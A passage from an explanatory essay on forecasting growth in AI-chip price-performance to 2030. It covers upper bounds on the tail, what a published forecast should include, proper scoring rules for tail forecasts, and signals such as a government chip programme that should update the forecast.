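A forecaster who believes in an upper bound could remove the probability above it and scale up the rest. Cutting the combined forecast at 130 removes 0.3% of the probability, lowers the 99th percentile from 63 to 55, and reduces the chance of a value above 50 from 1.5% to 1.3%. In the wide version of the baseline, the same cut lowers the 99th percentile from 204 to 91. Leaving 0.3% of the probability above the bound still lowers it to about 100, so most of the reduction doesn't require treating the bound as certain.

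Another option is to move the deleted probability to exactly 130. That suits a ceiling that progress would reach and stay at, such as a physical limit, but not the bound on M, which depends on several separate premises about costs, factories and designs.

For M, the probability should thin out above 130. One simple rule sets the chance of exceeding any higher value x at

0.3% × (130/x)³

This gives 0.04% at 260 and 0.0003% at 1,300. The exponent is a judgement, but any value above 1 makes the average of M finite. With an exponent of 3, the average is about 9.

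The 0.3% allows for the chance that a premise behind the bound is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to any argument that an event is impossible or nearly so. In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, nearly all of it from the possible flaw.

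They answer the objection that no argument can then ever be good enough by recommending a second, independent argument, since two are less likely to fail together. Two partly independent arguments support the bound on M. One multiplies limits on cost and design, while the other starts from factory capacity and gives a bound of 75. But both use the same limit on operations per unit of chip area, so a surprise in chip design could invalidate both.

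### What to publish

*Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* notes that central banks and policy institutions now routinely publish full predictive distributions. For M, a full distribution is still not enough, because readers who disagree about the programme need to be able to replace its probability with their own. A useful forecast includes:

- separate distributions with and without a programme
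- the probability p, the dates it covers and the conditions a programme has to meet
- the 5th, 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles, and the chance of passing thresholds that matter to users, such as 20 and 50
- each premise behind the bound and the probability left above it
- the data series, its version and its price basis

A reader who thinks a programme is 24% likely can use the separate distributions to calculate a 1.7% chance that M exceeds 50. The combined figure of 1.5% is not enough on its own to calculate this.

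The programme distribution is a conditional forecast, like Lafond and colleagues' forecasts for a given path of production, so the forecaster has to state the condition precisely. Observers can judge the forecast only if a programme starts.

They can judge p sooner, at the end of 2028. The logarithmic score for a yes-or-no event is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a lower score is better. If no programme starts, a forecaster who said 8% scores 0.08 and one who said 24% scores 0.27. If a programme does start, they score 2.5 and 1.4 respectively.

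Publishing the calculation also helps other people find mistakes in it. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error in each simple calculation, based partly on hospital dosing errors. At that rate, a forecast with 50 steps has about a 5% chance of containing at least one error, which is far higher than the probability it gives to values above 130.

### Scoring a forecast of the tail

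Once M is known, a scoring rule compares it with the published distribution. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their real beliefs. Three proper rules are useful here, and in each a lower score is better.

The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where y is the outcome and f(y) is the forecast's density there. Lower scores are better, and a forecast gets a lower score by concentrating probability near the outcome. If the forecaster cut the distribution off at 130 and M turned out to be 140, the score would be infinite.

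The quantile score judges one percentile. For a forecast q of the percentile at level a, it is

a × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − a) × (q − y) otherwise

At the 99th percentile, an outcome above q is penalized 99 times as heavily as one the same distance below it. This discourages forecasters from setting the percentile too low, while the smaller penalty keeps them from setting it far too high.

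The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score looks only at the part of the distribution above a threshold r:

∫ from r to ∞ of [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. A forecast does well if it gives little probability to values above r when the outcome is below r, and a lot when the outcome is above r.

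The table shows scores for two versions of the baseline, the ordinary one with K at 0.30 and the wide one with K at 0.45. All scores use the logarithm of M.

| Score | M = 10, ordinary | M = 10, wide | M = 50, ordinary | M = 50, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1.07 | 1.31 | 3.62 | 2.67 |
| Quantile, 99th percentile | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Threshold-weighted, above 20 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

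If M is 10, the ordinary version scores better under all three rules. If M is 50, the wide version scores better under two of them, but the ordinary version still has the better quantile score because 50 is below both 99th percentiles. A forecaster should therefore announce the scoring rules before the outcome is known.

Neither result would settle which version is right. The difference between two forecasts' logarithmic scores determines how much the odds between them change. An M of 10 would multiply the odds on the ordinary version by only 1.3, and an M of 50 would multiply the odds on the wide version by 2.6. Someone who began with even odds would still give the ordinary version a 28% chance after an M of 50.

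Checking how often outcomes exceed a percentile takes even longer. To show at the 5% significance level that outcomes exceed a given percentile less than 5% of the time, a forecaster needs 59 independent forecasts with no outcome above that percentile, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%. Collecting these from one series of non-overlapping five-year forecasts would take 295 years. Using many technologies is quicker if their errors are independent.

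It would also be misleading to wait for a large jump and then praise whoever predicted it. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *Forecaster's Dilemma* with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster knows the correct distribution for each case. An "extremist" uses the same distribution but shifts it upwards by 2.5, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all cases, the correct forecaster has a far better average logarithmic score, 1.22 against 5.90 (lower is better). But on the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist scores better, 1.88 against 2.30.

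The threshold-weighted score ranks the forecasts correctly, 0.018 against 0.575, because it also penalises false alarms in ordinary cases. But when Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts of extremes in other simulations, they found that the ordinary logarithmic score often identified the better forecast more reliably, since it used all the data. For M, the logarithmic score is the better main measure, and the threshold-weighted score is a useful check on values above 20.

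No proper score can judge the far tail completely. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that two forecasts can have nearly the same expected score and very different tails. For example, if you move one millionth of a correct forecast's probability to a curve with a much heavier tail, the average threshold-weighted score hardly changes, but far enough out, the heavier curve determines every probability. Individual percentiles don't have this problem, which is a good reason to publish and score them rather than the tail's mathematical shape.

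A forecaster can also test the method on past data. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) divides the test into how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and how far they exceed it. A forecast can be well calibrated overall and still get either one wrong. The baseline gives M a 7.8% chance of exceeding 20 and, if it does, an 18% chance of exceeding 50. At those rates, the estimated 160 five-year periods in the 53 technology records should include roughly 12 gains equivalent to M passing 20. That is enough for a rough test of how often large gains occur, but not of how far they exceed the threshold.

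### Signs that should change the forecast

When a sign appears, the forecaster updates p by multiplying its odds by how much more likely that sign is if a programme is coming than if it isn't. If p is 8%, the odds are 0.087. A sign that is twice as likely if a programme is coming raises them to 0.174, a probability of 15%. The sizes of the changes below are judgements.

| Sign | Change to the forecast |
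|---|---|
| A budget request or law assigns at least $50 billion a year to chip research | Raise p to about 24% |
| Orders for chipmaking machines and recruitment of engineers far exceed companies' public plans | Raise p to about 15% |
| The United States and China agree to limit advanced AI chips | Lower p to about 4% |
| No budget request, law or programme appears by the end of 2027 | Lower the chance of a 2028 start below 4% |
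| A firm or government orders a record number of existing chips | Leave p unchanged |

The forecast depends on when a government funds a programme as well as whether it does. If a government funds one at the start of 2028, p becomes 1, but the median of M rises only to about 6.0 because the programme's research would have little time to reach the chips on sale by 2030.

Some news should change the baseline instead. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If buyers keep moving from NVIDIA's chips to TPUs, M could rise without any strategic programme, though Epoch's planned change to the TPU prices it uses could reduce the rise.

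Each new year of price data should also shift the baseline. Suppose price-performance grows 20% in 2026 instead of 40%. The average growth rate, now based on ten yearly changes, falls slightly, and four years of the forecast remain. The median of M drops from 5.4 to 4.3 and the 95th percentile from 26 to 16. One weak year would change the forecast much more than a small revision to p would.

### Common mistakes

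Most errors in a combined forecast leave a visible trace.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Adding the programme's chance without reducing the baseline's weight | With p at 8%, the chance that M exceeds zero comes to 108% |
| Averaging percentiles instead of probabilities | In the fivefold example, the 99th percentile is 9.9 instead of 15 |
| Treating announced data-centre spending as a programme | p rises whenever a large company publishes its spending plans |
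| Using the programme's effect on spending as its effect on M | Doubling the budget appears to double price-performance |
| Confusing percentiles of price with those of price-performance | The 95th percentile of M is below its median |
| Giving zero probability to values above the bound | An outcome just above the bound produces an infinite logarithmic score |
| Scoring M with a different data series | A chip with faster 4-bit arithmetic shows no improvement |

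The last mistake is easy to make with Our World in Data's chart, which measures 32-bit performance. The right series, from Epoch AI, counts chips when suppliers sell them rather than when buyers switch them on, so a shortage of electricity could leave many chips sold in 2030 idle without lowering M.
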